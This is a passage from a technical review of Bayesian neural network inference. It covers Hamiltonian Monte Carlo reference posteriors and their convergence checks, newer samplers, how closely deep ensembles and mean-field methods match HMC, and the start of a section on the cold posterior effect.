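After a rejection, the particle goes back to $w$, and $w$ counts as a sample again.

The leapfrog method makes small errors in simulating the particle's motion, and the Metropolis test in the third stage removes the bias they would cause. If the simulation were exact, it would conserve energy and the test would accept every proposal. For a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, $U(w)=w^2/2$, and a particle that starts at $w=0$ with $m=1$ has an energy of 0.5. One leapfrog step of size 0.5 takes it to $w=0.5$ with an energy of 0.508, which gives an acceptance probability of 99%. A step of size 1.5 instead takes it to $w=1.5$ with an energy of 1.133, and the probability falls to 53%. In a large network the errors of all the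 weights add up, so the steps have to be tiny to keep the acceptance probability high.

### Why small batches break exactness

Every leapfrog step needs the gradient of $U$, which is a sum over the whole training set, and the acceptance test needs $U$ itself. Ordinary training avoids the full sum by estimating the gradient from a batch of $B$ examples out of $N$ and multiplying by $N/B$. The estimate is correct on average, but its error randomly perturbs the particle's momentum. If the error has variance $s^2$ for a given weight, each momentum update adds $\tfrac12\Delta^2s^2$ to the expected energy. A trajectory of length $\tau$ has $\tau/\Delta$ steps, so the total gain is $\tfrac12\tau\Delta s^2$ per weight. This extra energy makes the particle spend too much time where the posterior density is low.

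With 40,960 training examples and batches of 80, the noise variance $s^2$ is about 21 million times the variance of a single example's gradient. An acceptance test on the full data could correct the bias, but it would reject almost every proposal after such a gain in energy, and it would add back some of the computation that the small batches had saved.

Stochastic-gradient MCMC drops the test and limits the heating with small steps or friction. Izmailov and colleagues still call these methods fundamentally biased, and they cite a 2015 argument by Betancourt that HMC is incompatible with subsampling the data. They also mention an exception, a 2020 small-batch method by Zhang and colleagues that is exact in the limit of a long run.

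### The 2021 reference posterior

Earlier attempts to run HMC on neural networks with the full data mostly used small networks and at most 100 leapfrog steps per sample. Izmailov and colleagues used tens of thousands of steps per sample.

They used a CNN-LSTM text classifier for the IMDB film reviews and a smaller network, the 20-layer ResNet-20-FRN, for images. FRN stands for filter response normalisation, which they used in place of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in the batch, which makes the likelihood hard to interpret. They also chose a smooth activation function because it raised the acceptance rate. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so each of the 512 TPU devices (Google's machine-learning chips) got 80. They left out data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered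 copies of the images, because it makes the posterior density random and doesn't correspond to a valid likelihood.

The length of each trajectory comes from a simple case. If the target is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, the particle swings like a weight on a spring:

$$w(t)=w(0)\cos(t/\alpha)+\alpha\,m(0)\sin(t/\alpha).$$

After a quarter of a period, at $t=\pi\alpha/2$, the cosine is zero and the position is $\alpha\,m(0)$. This depends only on the random momentum, so the sample is independent of the previous one. A much shorter trajectory would end near its starting point, and one lasting half a period would end at $-w(0)$.

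A network's posterior is not a Gaussian of this kind. But Izmailov and colleagues argue that in a large network the prior mostly determines the scale of the posterior, and in their samples most weights did have a spread close to the prior's. They therefore set $\alpha$ to the prior standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 the prior variance was 1/5 and the step size 0.00001, so

$$\tau=\frac{\pi\sqrt{1/5}}{2}\approx0.7025,\qquad L=\frac{\tau}{\Delta}\approx70{,}248.$$

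Each leapfrog step requires a gradient over all the training images, about as much work as one epoch of ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains of 290 iterations, with 70,248 leapfrog steps per iteration. They discarded the first 50 iterations of each chain as burn-in, the period before a chain has settled. In total, the chains needed $3\times290\times70{,}248$ steps, equivalent to about 61 million epochs. In the same study, a single conventional network took 500 epochs and a deep ensemble of 50 took 25,000. At roughly an hour per sample, the three chains would take about twelve days in parallel.

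| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains × kept samples | 3 × 240 | 3 × 40 | 3 × 400 |
| Prior variance | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Leapfrog steps per sample | 70,248 | 70,248 | 24,836 |
| Time per sample | about 1 hour | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, HMC classified 89.6% of images correctly, the deep ensemble 88.5% and the single network 83.4%. HMC therefore made 37% fewer errors than the single network but only 10% fewer than the ensemble, and it needed about 2,400 times as much computation as the ensemble. All three accuracies are low for this dataset, since the classifier that Ding and colleagues used in their evaluation study reached 95.3%. The HMC reference makes about twice as many mistakes as that classifier, so results on how well it ranks its mistakes may not carry over to a stronger network.

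### What R-hat measures

HMC is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite run can rule out an undiscovered region containing most of the posterior probability, so they could only look for signs that HMC had not converged. When they varied the length of the burn-in, performance showed no trend on IMDB, while on CIFAR-10 it improved slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations. On an artificial regression problem, two chains with different starting points gave almost identical predictions.

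Their main check was R-hat, a diagnostic that Gelman and Rubin published in 1992. It compares the variation between chains with the variation inside them. Choose a quantity to follow, such as the probability that the network gives to "cat" for one test image. With $M$ chains of $N$ samples, let $b$ be the variance of the $M$ chain averages and $W$ the average variance within a chain. Then

$$\hat R=\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+b}{W}-\frac{N-1}{MN}.$$

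If all the chains sample the same distribution, their averages nearly coincide, so $b$ is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If they are stuck in different regions, $b$ is large compared with $W$ and R-hat rises above 1. With three chains of 240 samples, the formula reduces to about $0.996+1.33\,b/W$.

About 91% of the predicted class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set had an R-hat below 1.1, and about 98% on IMDB. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very high one, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions in weight space. This need not affect predictions, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the network's output, so chains in different places can still represent the same functions. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that HMC mixes surprisingly well in its predictions, though not perfectly in its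 weights. They also found that, for the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one, which suggests that a single chain was not trapped in a small region.

However, R-hat is a weak test for the images that matter in failure detection, because it measures disagreement between chains relative to the variation within each chain. Suppose the probability of the correct class jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1 within every chain, as Izmailov and colleagues observed for some CIFAR-10 images, and the three chain averages are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The variance within a chain is then about 0.24, the variance between the averages is 0.01, and R-hat is 1.05, which is below the usual threshold of 1.1. Yet if only two classes are plausible, one chain predicts the wrong class and another the right one. The pooled average of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is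 enough to change the order of doubtful images. In the earlier example with three weight settings, an error of nine percentage points reversed a ranking.

### Chains that disagree

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, tested the released chains more directly. They averaged the predictions within each chain and counted the images for which all three chains chose the same class. All three agreed on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but on fewer than 60% under some corruptions. The chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on certain corruptions, and the second chain was less robust than the other two to every corruption in the study.

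Some disagreement is inevitable with only 240 samples per chain. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset tested. The real chains therefore differed by more than the small sample size would explain, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that each chain had explored only part of the posterior's range of predictions. An additional chain would probably have covered more of that range.

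This comparison is weakened by resampling the 240 draws as if they were independent. Successive draws from one chain are usually correlated, so the artificial chains probably vary less than real reruns would. This could explain part of the gap between 90% and somewhat over 94% on the ordinary test images, but it is a much less plausible explanation for agreement below 60%. The evidence that the chains had not converged is therefore strong for corrupted images and moderate for ordinary ones.

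Even on clean images, disagreement between the chains is a problem for a study of error ranking. The chains disagreed on 10% of the test images, and HMC misclassified 10.4%. These are not necessarily the same images, but an image on which the chains choose different classes is likely to have a doubtful prediction. The reference is therefore probably least stable on the images whose ranking most affects AUROC. If another method differs from HMC by a point or two in accuracy or AUROC, it is hard to attribute the difference to more exact inference without seeing the results for each chain.

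### Making only some weights random

Sharma and colleagues argue that if 512 TPU devices can't produce a faithful posterior over all the weights, Bayesian principles alone are no reason to treat every weight as random. One could instead train most of the network in the ordinary way, fix those weights, and infer a distribution over the rest.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a network needs very little randomness to represent any distribution of outputs. Drawing a random output $y$ for an input $x$ is equivalent to computing a fixed function of $x$ and some independent noise. A wide enough network can approximate this function if the function is continuous and the noise enters at an early enough layer. They prove that $n$ random biases are enough for an output with $n$ dimensions, provided that such a continuous function exists. For classification, a deterministic network can output the class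 probabilities directly. Noise in every weight can even do harm, because a layer of limited width may then lose information about the input.

This shows what such networks can represent, not what they learn from a limited training set. For that, Sharma and colleagues compared fully and partly random networks with four inference methods on eight datasets. They found no consistent advantage in making every weight random. With mean-field variational inference on a large image network, making every weight random was worse than making none random:

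| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| Input layer only | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

These figures are weak evidence about exact inference, since a crude approximation might hurt performance more when it covers more weights. The HMC experiments are more relevant, although they used small regression networks. Sharma and colleagues first trained a MAP solution and then sampled only its largest weights, increasing the number step by step. On ordinary test data, performance improved at first and then levelled off. They also sorted each dataset by one input feature and held out the middle tenth as the test set, so the network had to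 predict in a region where it had no training data. On these test sets, performance improved at first and then got worse as more weights were sampled.

A partly random network, in which only some weights are random, has a different posterior from the full network, and Sharma and colleagues stress that it does not approximate the full network's predictions. Convergence is easier to achieve with fewer random weights, but such a network can't be used to test whether closeness to the full posterior helps. That may not matter to a user who only wants useful predictions. The experiments measured accuracy, log-likelihood and regression error, so they don't show whether partly random networks rank their errors as well as full networks do.

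### Newer samplers

Since 2021, research on sampling has concentrated on cutting the cost, and several new methods give up the Metropolis test to do so. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, introduced a method called MILE, which still uses gradients over the full training data. Its particle moves at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction:

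$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Big(\tfrac{1}{d-1}\nabla\log p(w\mid D)\,dt+\eta\,dB\Big),$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1, $d$ is the number of weights, $dB$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes any push along the direction of travel. In continuous time, this motion has the posterior as its stationary distribution.

Sommer and colleagues drop the Metropolis test because the energy error grows with the number of weights. To keep the acceptance rate constant, a larger network needs smaller steps, so the particle moves more slowly. Without the test, a slight reduction in step size is supposed to make the remaining bias negligible next to the errors from a poor starting point and a limited number of samples. An experiment in the 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues gives this some support. They switched the test off for 50 iterations and increased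 the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The average acceptance probability that the test would have given fell from 72% to 22%, but the log-likelihood only fell from −0.331 to −0.341. At a step size of 0.0005, the log-likelihood dropped to −0.895. A moderate violation of exactness therefore had little effect on the average log-likelihood, though that average could hide changes in the ranking of individual images.

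MILE first trains several networks, as in a deep ensemble, and starts one chain from each. A chain takes 50,000 steps to warm up and adjust its settings, then 10,000 to collect samples. Each step uses two gradient evaluations, so a chain uses 120,000, compared with about 20 million for each chain of the 2021 reference on CIFAR-10. Sommer and colleagues compared MILE with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses its own trajectory lengths. On a protein dataset, MILE's sampling took 19.5 minutes instead of 153, after 12 minutes to train the starting networks. MILE saved no time on the smallest dataset. The largest network in the study had 106,190 weights.

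Sommer and colleagues report two measures of sample quality. The first is effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated ones. The second is a version of R-hat that divides each chain into four parts and compares them. MILE did better than the No-U-Turn Sampler on both. But the parts of a chain can agree even if the whole chain stays in one small region, so these results are evidence only of good local exploration.

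Small batches are harder to justify, but Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the bias they introduce by changing their order. Their method, SMS-UBU, divides the training data into batches and goes through them from first to last, then from last to first, so that many of the errors cancel. Halving the step size then cuts the bias to about a quarter, compared with roughly half for randomly chosen batches. Paulin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for targets with a single smooth peak and confirm the rate on a one-dimensional Gaussian.

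A network's posterior has many peaks, so they change the target. They add a penalty that keeps the weights near a trained solution $w^*$:

$$U^*(w)=U(w)+\frac{\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}.$$

They also confine the weights to a box around $w^*$. Sampling then takes 40 epochs after 20 epochs of training, and a single consumer graphics card was enough for networks with six convolutional layers. R-hat was close to 1 across groups of four chains, but they computed it from the average training loss, and all four chains in a group started near the same solution. The diagnostic therefore supports convergence to the restricted distribution, which Paulin and colleagues warn can be far from the full posterior. They combine chains from several solutions to get closer to the full posterior.

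In the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the restricted sampler also predicted better than two stochastic-gradient versions of HMC that tried to sample the whole posterior. Every method ran for only 40 epochs, so this does not show that the restricted distribution is the better target. It may only be easier to sample in that time.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) used the largest networks in this group of studies in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* They adapted MILE to small batches and applied the result, SMILE, to an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, a vision transformer with 22 million and a small language model with 10.8 million. They started from the idea that batch noise could replace the random noise the sampler needs. In continuous time, this works if the noise is equally strong in every direction. They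 prove that otherwise the chain settles into the wrong distribution. Real batch noise is very uneven, so SMILE estimates its size for each weight and rescales the weights to even it out.

The rescaling helps but doesn't make the sampling exact. In one test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a known answer and correlated noise, it reduced a measure of squared bias from 0.50 to 0.055. Two standard stochastic-gradient samplers scored 0.19 and 0.24, and the full-batch method scored 0.0001. On small regression problems, SMILE came close to MILE when both made the same number of passes over the data. On one of the three datasets, the test log-likelihood was still 2.02 against 2.20, a difference several times the reported standard deviations, although the 2026 paper describes the gap as entirely closed.

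On large networks the sampler diverged until Sommer, Diao and colleagues added a rule that rejects any step whose energy error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors. This rule prevents divergence but, unlike the Metropolis test, doesn't guarantee that the sampler targets the right distribution. They considered the Metropolis test likely to reject nearly every step at this scale and thought it would take too much computation, and they accept that some bias remains. Their large-network comparisons measure prediction quality, which can be good even when the samples are far from the posterior.

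Shahbaba and Moslemi (2026), in *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)*, keep an acceptance test but often use an approximate posterior density in it. Their algorithm takes a normal HMC step with the exact density when it is far from all earlier samples. At a moderate distance, a second neural network estimates the density, and very close to an earlier sample, the algorithm reuses that sample's stored value. This saves many passes over the data, but a test with approximate densities no longer guarantees samples from the exact posterior.

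| Method | Gradients | Acceptance test | Largest network | Evidence on convergence or bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, Izmailov and colleagues | Full data | Exact | CNN-LSTM for text | R-hat between chains, for predictions and weights |
| MILE | Full data | None | 106,190 weights | Effective sample size and R-hat within chains |
| SMS-UBU | Small batches | None | Six convolutional layers plus dense layers | R-hat between chains near one solution, for training loss |
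| SMILE | Small batches | Safeguard only | 22 million weights | Measured bias on ten-dimensional targets |

MILE, SMS-UBU and SMILE can all combine chains that start from separately trained networks. If the chains are weighted equally and each stays near its starting point, the combined average, like that of a deep ensemble, does not weight regions by their posterior probability. The average could then be wrong even if every chain sampled its own region perfectly. The three 2021 chains are also weighted equally, so they have the same problem to the extent that they explored different regions.

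## How closely deep ensembles and other approximations match the reference

Developers usually judged approximate inference methods by accuracy and calibration, but a method can do well on both without coming close to the Bayesian model average. The HMC samples from 2021 let Izmailov and colleagues measure directly how much the predictions of less compute-intensive methods differed from those of the reference posterior.

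### Agreement and total variation

Let $\bar p_c(x_i)$ be the probability that the reference gives to class $c$ for test input $x_i$, and let $\bar q_c(x_i)$ be the probability from a cheaper method. Agreement is the share of the $n$ inputs for which both have the same top class:

$$\mathrm{agreement}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_c \bar q_c(x_i)=\arg\max_c \bar p_c(x_i)\Big].$$

Total variation also takes account of the probabilities. It is half the summed absolute difference between them, averaged over inputs:

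$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12\sum_c\big|\bar q_c(x_i)-\bar p_c(x_i)\big|.$$

Total variation runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If the reference gives three classes probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the approximation gives them (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the total variation is 0.2. Both predictions have the same top class, so the input still counts as full agreement.

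The total variation between an approximation's predictions and the reference's partly constrains failure detection. On any input, no class probability can differ by more than the total variation, so the simplest error score, one minus the maximum probability, can't either. If the reference scores of two inputs differ by more than the sum of their total variations, the approximation will rank them in the same order. Otherwise, the order may change.

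### The results on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues computed both measures on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They compared one HMC chain with the average of the other two to see how well HMC matches itself. SGLD (stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics), the simplest stochastic-gradient sampler, adds noise to each ordinary training step. Of the samplers, a small-batch version of HMC with a step size that rises and falls in cycles came closest to the HMC reference.

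| Method | Agreement | Total variation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 100% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 78% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 69% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 65% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 47% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 0% |

The last column rescales the total variations so that the single network is at 0% and HMC's match with itself is at 100%. On this scale, a deep ensemble closes about two thirds of the gap, and mean-field inference closes about half.

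The ensemble is clearly closer to HMC than mean-field inference is, and about as close as SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues claim in their April 2021 preprint that ensembles beat SGLD on total variation, but their table shows SGLD slightly closer to HMC, at 0.110 versus 0.115. In the abstract of the published version, they claim only that the two are "similarly close" to HMC. A difference of 0.005 would mean little, since the HMC chains differ from one another by 0.074.

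Izmailov and colleagues still call the predictions of all the less compute-intensive methods distinct from HMC's. In a draft of their paper, they wrote more bluntly that these methods fail to match HMC. This is compatible with "similarly close", because ensembles and SGLD can be equally far from the reference in different directions. The figures are for one small network without data augmentation, and for an ensemble of 50 networks rather than the five used in the ensembles discussed earlier.

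### A competition to match HMC

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) describes a competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which the goal was to match HMC as closely as possible. The tasks covered image recognition, regression, covariate shift and medicine. The smaller of the two tracks used CIFAR-10. The larger added retinal photographs of diabetic patients, the MedMNIST collection of small medical images, and regression problems with a gap in the training data.

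Entrants had to use a prescribed network for each dataset, because a different architecture would have a different posterior. According to the organisers' guide, *Getting Started*, the final datasets came with every test label replaced by zero, and the rules forbade using the true labels. Entrants submitted one probability per class for each image and 1,000 draws from their predictive distribution for each regression input. The organisers scored these predictions against their own HMC samples for the same networks, so being more accurate than HMC did not improve a method's score.

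The competition drew hundreds of submissions, and all the winning entries approximated the posterior with several modes, or separate peaks. Team ApproxBayes announced in *Neurips* (2021) that it had won both tracks. RIKEN AIP (2021), the Japanese research centre where most of the team worked, traces the winning method to *The Bayesian Learning Rule* and a 2020 paper on a constraint in the same rule.

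The learning rule trains a distribution over weights in much the same way as ordinary training updates a single setting. Suppose the distribution is a Gaussian with a mean $m$ and a precision $s$ (the inverse of the variance) for each weight, and $U$ is the negative log posterior. One update with step size $\rho$ is

$$s\leftarrow(1-\rho)\,s+\rho\,\mathbb E_q\big[\nabla^2U(w)\big],\qquad m\leftarrow m-\frac{\rho}{s}\,\mathbb E_q\big[\nabla U(w)\big].$$

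The precision $s$ moves towards the average curvature of $U$, so the distribution narrows for weights that the data determine well. The mean moves downhill, in smaller steps where the precision is high. In a network the curvature can be negative, which can make $s$ negative and the Gaussian invalid. With $s=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and an average curvature of −2, the new precision would be −0.5. The 2020 paper adds a correction of $\rho^2(\mathbb E_q[\nabla^2U]-s)^2/2s$, which changes the result to 0.625 and keeps the precision positive in general. A Gaussian has only one mode, so an approximation with several modes needs more than one Gaussian.

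The organisers conclude that representing multiple modes is relatively important. The winners' methods support this, although the teams also differed in skill, effort and computing power. The entries for each task shared a network and a test set, so they would be well suited to checking whether entries closer to HMC ranked errors better.

All five members of the winning team later contributed to *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), which reports training large networks, including the language model GPT-2, from scratch with a variational optimiser called IVON. IVON consistently matched or outperformed Adam, a standard optimiser, with almost the same amount of computation. IVON is also a mean-field method, with an independent Gaussian for each weight, so the weak result for mean-field inference in 2021 may partly reflect how Izmailov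 and colleagues trained it. But Adam doesn't sample from the posterior, so outperforming it doesn't show that IVON is closer to HMC.

### Why several training runs approximate an average

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), who both worked on the HMC study, explain in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* why a deep ensemble comes close to HMC even though it does not sample from the posterior. They treat the Bayesian model average as an integral to be estimated from very few points, perhaps 10 to 100 weight settings. They argue that drawing exact samples would be wasteful with so few points, because some would be nearly redundant, and that it is better to choose points in regions with a lot of posterior probability whose predictions differ from one another. Training from different random starts tends to do this, since each run usually ends in a different basin, a region of weight space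 in which gradient descent leads to the same solution.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of points can matter. For one input, suppose the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 between basins and 0.1 within each basin. Averaging $K$ samples from a single basin leaves an error with variance

$$\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{K},$$

whereas taking each of the $K$ samples from a different, randomly chosen basin leaves

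$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{K}.$$

With 50 samples, the typical error is 0.20 when they all come from a single basin and 0.03 when they come from separate basins. Extra samples from the same basin hardly reduce the error. Wilson and Izmailov found this pattern in a small regression problem, where they compared a deep ensemble and a mean-field approximation with ten HMC chains of 500 samples each. Adding networks to the ensemble brought its predictions much closer to HMC's, while adding mean-field samples made very little difference.

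The calculation favours ensembles because it assumes that their members are random draws from each basin. Training instead moves each network towards a point of low loss, where predictions tend to be more confident than the average over the surrounding region. For example, if the logit for a binary decision is 2 at the centre of a basin and varies around that value with a variance of 4, the predicted probability is 0.88 at the centre but averages about 0.78 over the basin. Adding networks won't remove this error if they all share it. Wilson and Izmailov recommend MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each trained network and averages predictions over all the Gaussians. They report that it performs better than plain ensembles.

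For most test images, a single HMC chain produced predictions nearly as varied as those of three chains combined. If the posterior consisted of separate basins and predictions hardly varied within each one, a chain confined to one basin should have produced much less variety. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior contains connected regions with very different predictions and that HMC can move through them. A Gaussian fitted around one solution stays close to that solution, so the ensemble may outperform it by covering more of weight space, whether or not barriers separate the solutions.

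### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson (2020) argued in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average. When ensembles became popular, researchers often presented them as a non-Bayesian rival to mean-field inference and treated their success as a reason to give up on Bayesian methods, which Wilson considered a mistake. *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging* similarly classes ensembles among the "not-explicitly-Bayesian" methods that still approximate a Bayesian average. Wilson and Izmailov answer nine objections to calling ensembles Bayesian.

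One objection comes from a note by Tom Minka that distinguishes Bayesian averaging from model combination. A combination can represent rules that no single model can, and it keeps several models however much data arrive, whereas a Bayesian average only reflects uncertainty about which model is right and so converges on one as data accumulate. Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles behave like Bayesian averages, because their members also converge on the same solution when the data rule out all others. By that test, Monte Carlo dropout is less Bayesian than an ensemble, since its random masks keep producing different networks.

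Another objection to calling deep ensembles Bayesian is that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the exact posterior. Wilson and Izmailov accept this but point out that the Laplace approximation and Gaussian variational inference don't converge to it either. This is a fair answer to anyone who considers those two methods Bayesian.

Their answer to the objection that an ensemble counts every network equally is weaker. Wilson and Izmailov expect the correct weights to be nearly equal because separately trained networks have similar losses and similar surroundings. In a large network, however, the similarity would have to be extraordinarily close. A difference of 0.0001 in the average loss over 40,960 training examples changes the posterior density by a factor of about 60. The volume of a region is even more sensitive. In a network with 250,000 weights, if the posterior around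 one solution is 0.01% more sharply curved in every direction than around another, a Gaussian approximation gives that solution's region less volume by a factor of

$$(1.0001)^{250{,}000/2}\approx 270{,}000.$$

They also argue that unequal weights make no sense if the average is treated as a numerical integral, but a numerical integral has to weight each point by how much of the total it represents, so the weights must be unequal when the regions differ in probability. The ensemble may still predict much like the posterior if each region contains a similar variety of functions, because the weights would then hardly affect the predictions. The measured agreement of 91.5% gives this some support, but similar losses among the networks do not imply it.

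On CIFAR-10, the ensemble approximated the reference more closely than mean-field inference did. If other studies find that an ensemble detects errors better than mean-field inference, that result is therefore no evidence against exact inference. It is not good evidence for exact inference either, because the ensemble may simply classify more inputs correctly.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

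The clearest evidence that a poor approximation can discard useful uncertainty comes from networks trained on two separated clusters of data. Many functions can fit both clusters but differ in the gap between them, so a good approximation should be uncertain there. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some popular approximations can't be uncertain in the gap, at least in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged).

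The proof is short for Monte Carlo dropout. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the random switch on hidden unit $h$, with the trained weights $u_h$, $b_h$ and $v_h$ fixed. The network's output is $f(x)=b+\sum_h v_h\varepsilon_h\max(0,u_h^\top x+b_h)$. The switches are independent, so the variances of the units simply add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_h v_h^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon_h]\,\max(0,\,u_h^\top x+b_h)^2.$$

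Every term is convex in $x$, so their sum is too. A convex function can't rise between two points above the larger of its values at those points. If the variance is low in each cluster, it must also be low in the gap between them.

Mean-field inference also makes the first-layer weights random, and the result is slightly weaker. Take a point $p$ in one cluster and a point $q$ in the other, on opposite sides of the origin, and a point $r$ on the line between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

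$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 in both clusters, it can't exceed 0.14 at $r$. The exact posterior avoids this limit because its weights are correlated, so they can vary together in ways that cancel out at the training data but not in the gap. Foong and colleagues found strong empirical evidence that exact inference in the same networks gives high uncertainty in the gap, so the approximation, not the model, causes the low uncertainty there.

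Lost variance of this kind can change the order of error scores. For a binary classifier whose logit has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

$$\bar p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose an input in the gap has a mean logit of 2. With the standard deviation of 0.14 that mean-field inference allows, its probability is 0.88. If the exact posterior had a standard deviation of 3, the probability would be 0.72. An input inside a cluster with a probability of 0.80 should then rank as safer than the one in the gap, but the approximation puts them in the opposite order.

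Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argued that mean-field inference is much less restrictive in deeper networks, because multiplying layers together can produce correlated effects even when every weight is independent. In a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with independent weights, the variance is $\sigma_1^2x_1^2+\sigma_2^2x_2^2$, which is zero at the input (1, 1) only if neither weight varies. Adding a layer gives $f(x)=u(v_1x_1+v_2x_2)$. If $v_1$ stays close to 1 and $v_2$ close to −1 while $u$ varies freely, the variance is nearly proportional to $(x_1-x_2)^2$, so it is close to zero at (1, 1) and large at (1, 0). Because $u$ multiplies both terms, their variations cancel at some inputs and not at others. Farquhar and colleagues examined the posteriors of small networks with HMC, compared Gaussians with independent and correlated weights in large networks, and concluded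 that depth can take the place of an elaborate distribution over weights.

Foong and colleagues agree about deeper networks, proving that with more than one hidden layer, some mean-field and dropout distributions give flexible uncertainty estimates, including high variance in a gap between data clusters. But they object that training is not guaranteed to find these distributions. In their experiments, variational inference in deeper networks often still produced too little uncertainty between clusters. The two papers therefore disagree more about what training finds in practice than about what mean-field distributions can represent.

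In Wilson and Izmailov's regression example, the mean-field approximation was overconfident between clusters of data compared with HMC, and an ensemble of 50 networks followed HMC more closely. All of this evidence concerns the size of the uncertainty, and most of it comes from problems small enough to plot. Whether these differences matter for an image classifier depends on how many of its errors occur on inputs that fall between clusters of data.

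### What the fidelity measures miss

Agreement and total variation are averages over all test inputs, and most CIFAR-10 images are easy to classify. The deep ensemble's average total variation of 0.115 could come from a total variation of 0.02 on 80% of the images and almost 0.50 on the other 20%. The averages therefore don't show how closely a method matches HMC on images with uncertain predictions, which largely determine AUROC.

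The published percentages suggest that HMC is wrong on many of the images where it and the ensemble disagree. The two chose different classes for 8.5% of the test images, and at least one of them must be wrong on each. Their accuracies differ by about one percentage point, so HMC can be right on at most slightly more than half of these images. It is wrong on the rest, which make up at least 3.7% of the test set and about a third or more of HMC's mistakes.

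Neither measure takes account of the order of the error scores. Suppose a reference classifies 100 inputs into two classes, with a confidence of 0.9 on 90 correct predictions and 0.6 on 10 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1. One approximation lowers the confidence of every correct prediction to 0.8, and another raises the confidence of every wrong prediction to 0.95:

| | Agreement | Total variation | AUROC |
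|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions lowered to 0.8 | 100% | 0.090 | 1 |
| Wrong predictions raised to 0.95 | 100% | 0.035 | 0 |

The approximation with the lower total variation ranks every error as safer than every correct prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues also compare each method's distribution of predictive entropy. Entropy is closer to an error signal, but two methods can have identical distributions and assign the high values to different images. Agreement and total variation also ignore how much the individual predictions behind each average vary, so they can't show whether a method reproduces HMC's mutual information.

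A better measure of fidelity would compare how two methods rank the doubtful images, for instance by the rank correlation between their error scores. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that a method reproduces HMC's ranking, including HMC's confident mistakes.

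## The cold posterior effect

Approximating the exact posterior more closely is worthwhile only if the exact posterior predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that it did not for two standard networks. Sampling from a sharper distribution than the posterior gave better predictions, which they called the cold posterior effect. If the posterior itself is at fault, a better approximation only brings a network closer to a distribution that predicts poorly. In later experiments, much of the effect came from particular choices of data, prior and training method, which have different implications for exact inference.

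### Cooling the posterior or only the likelihood

Let $U(w)$ be the potential energy from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The posterior at temperature $T$ is

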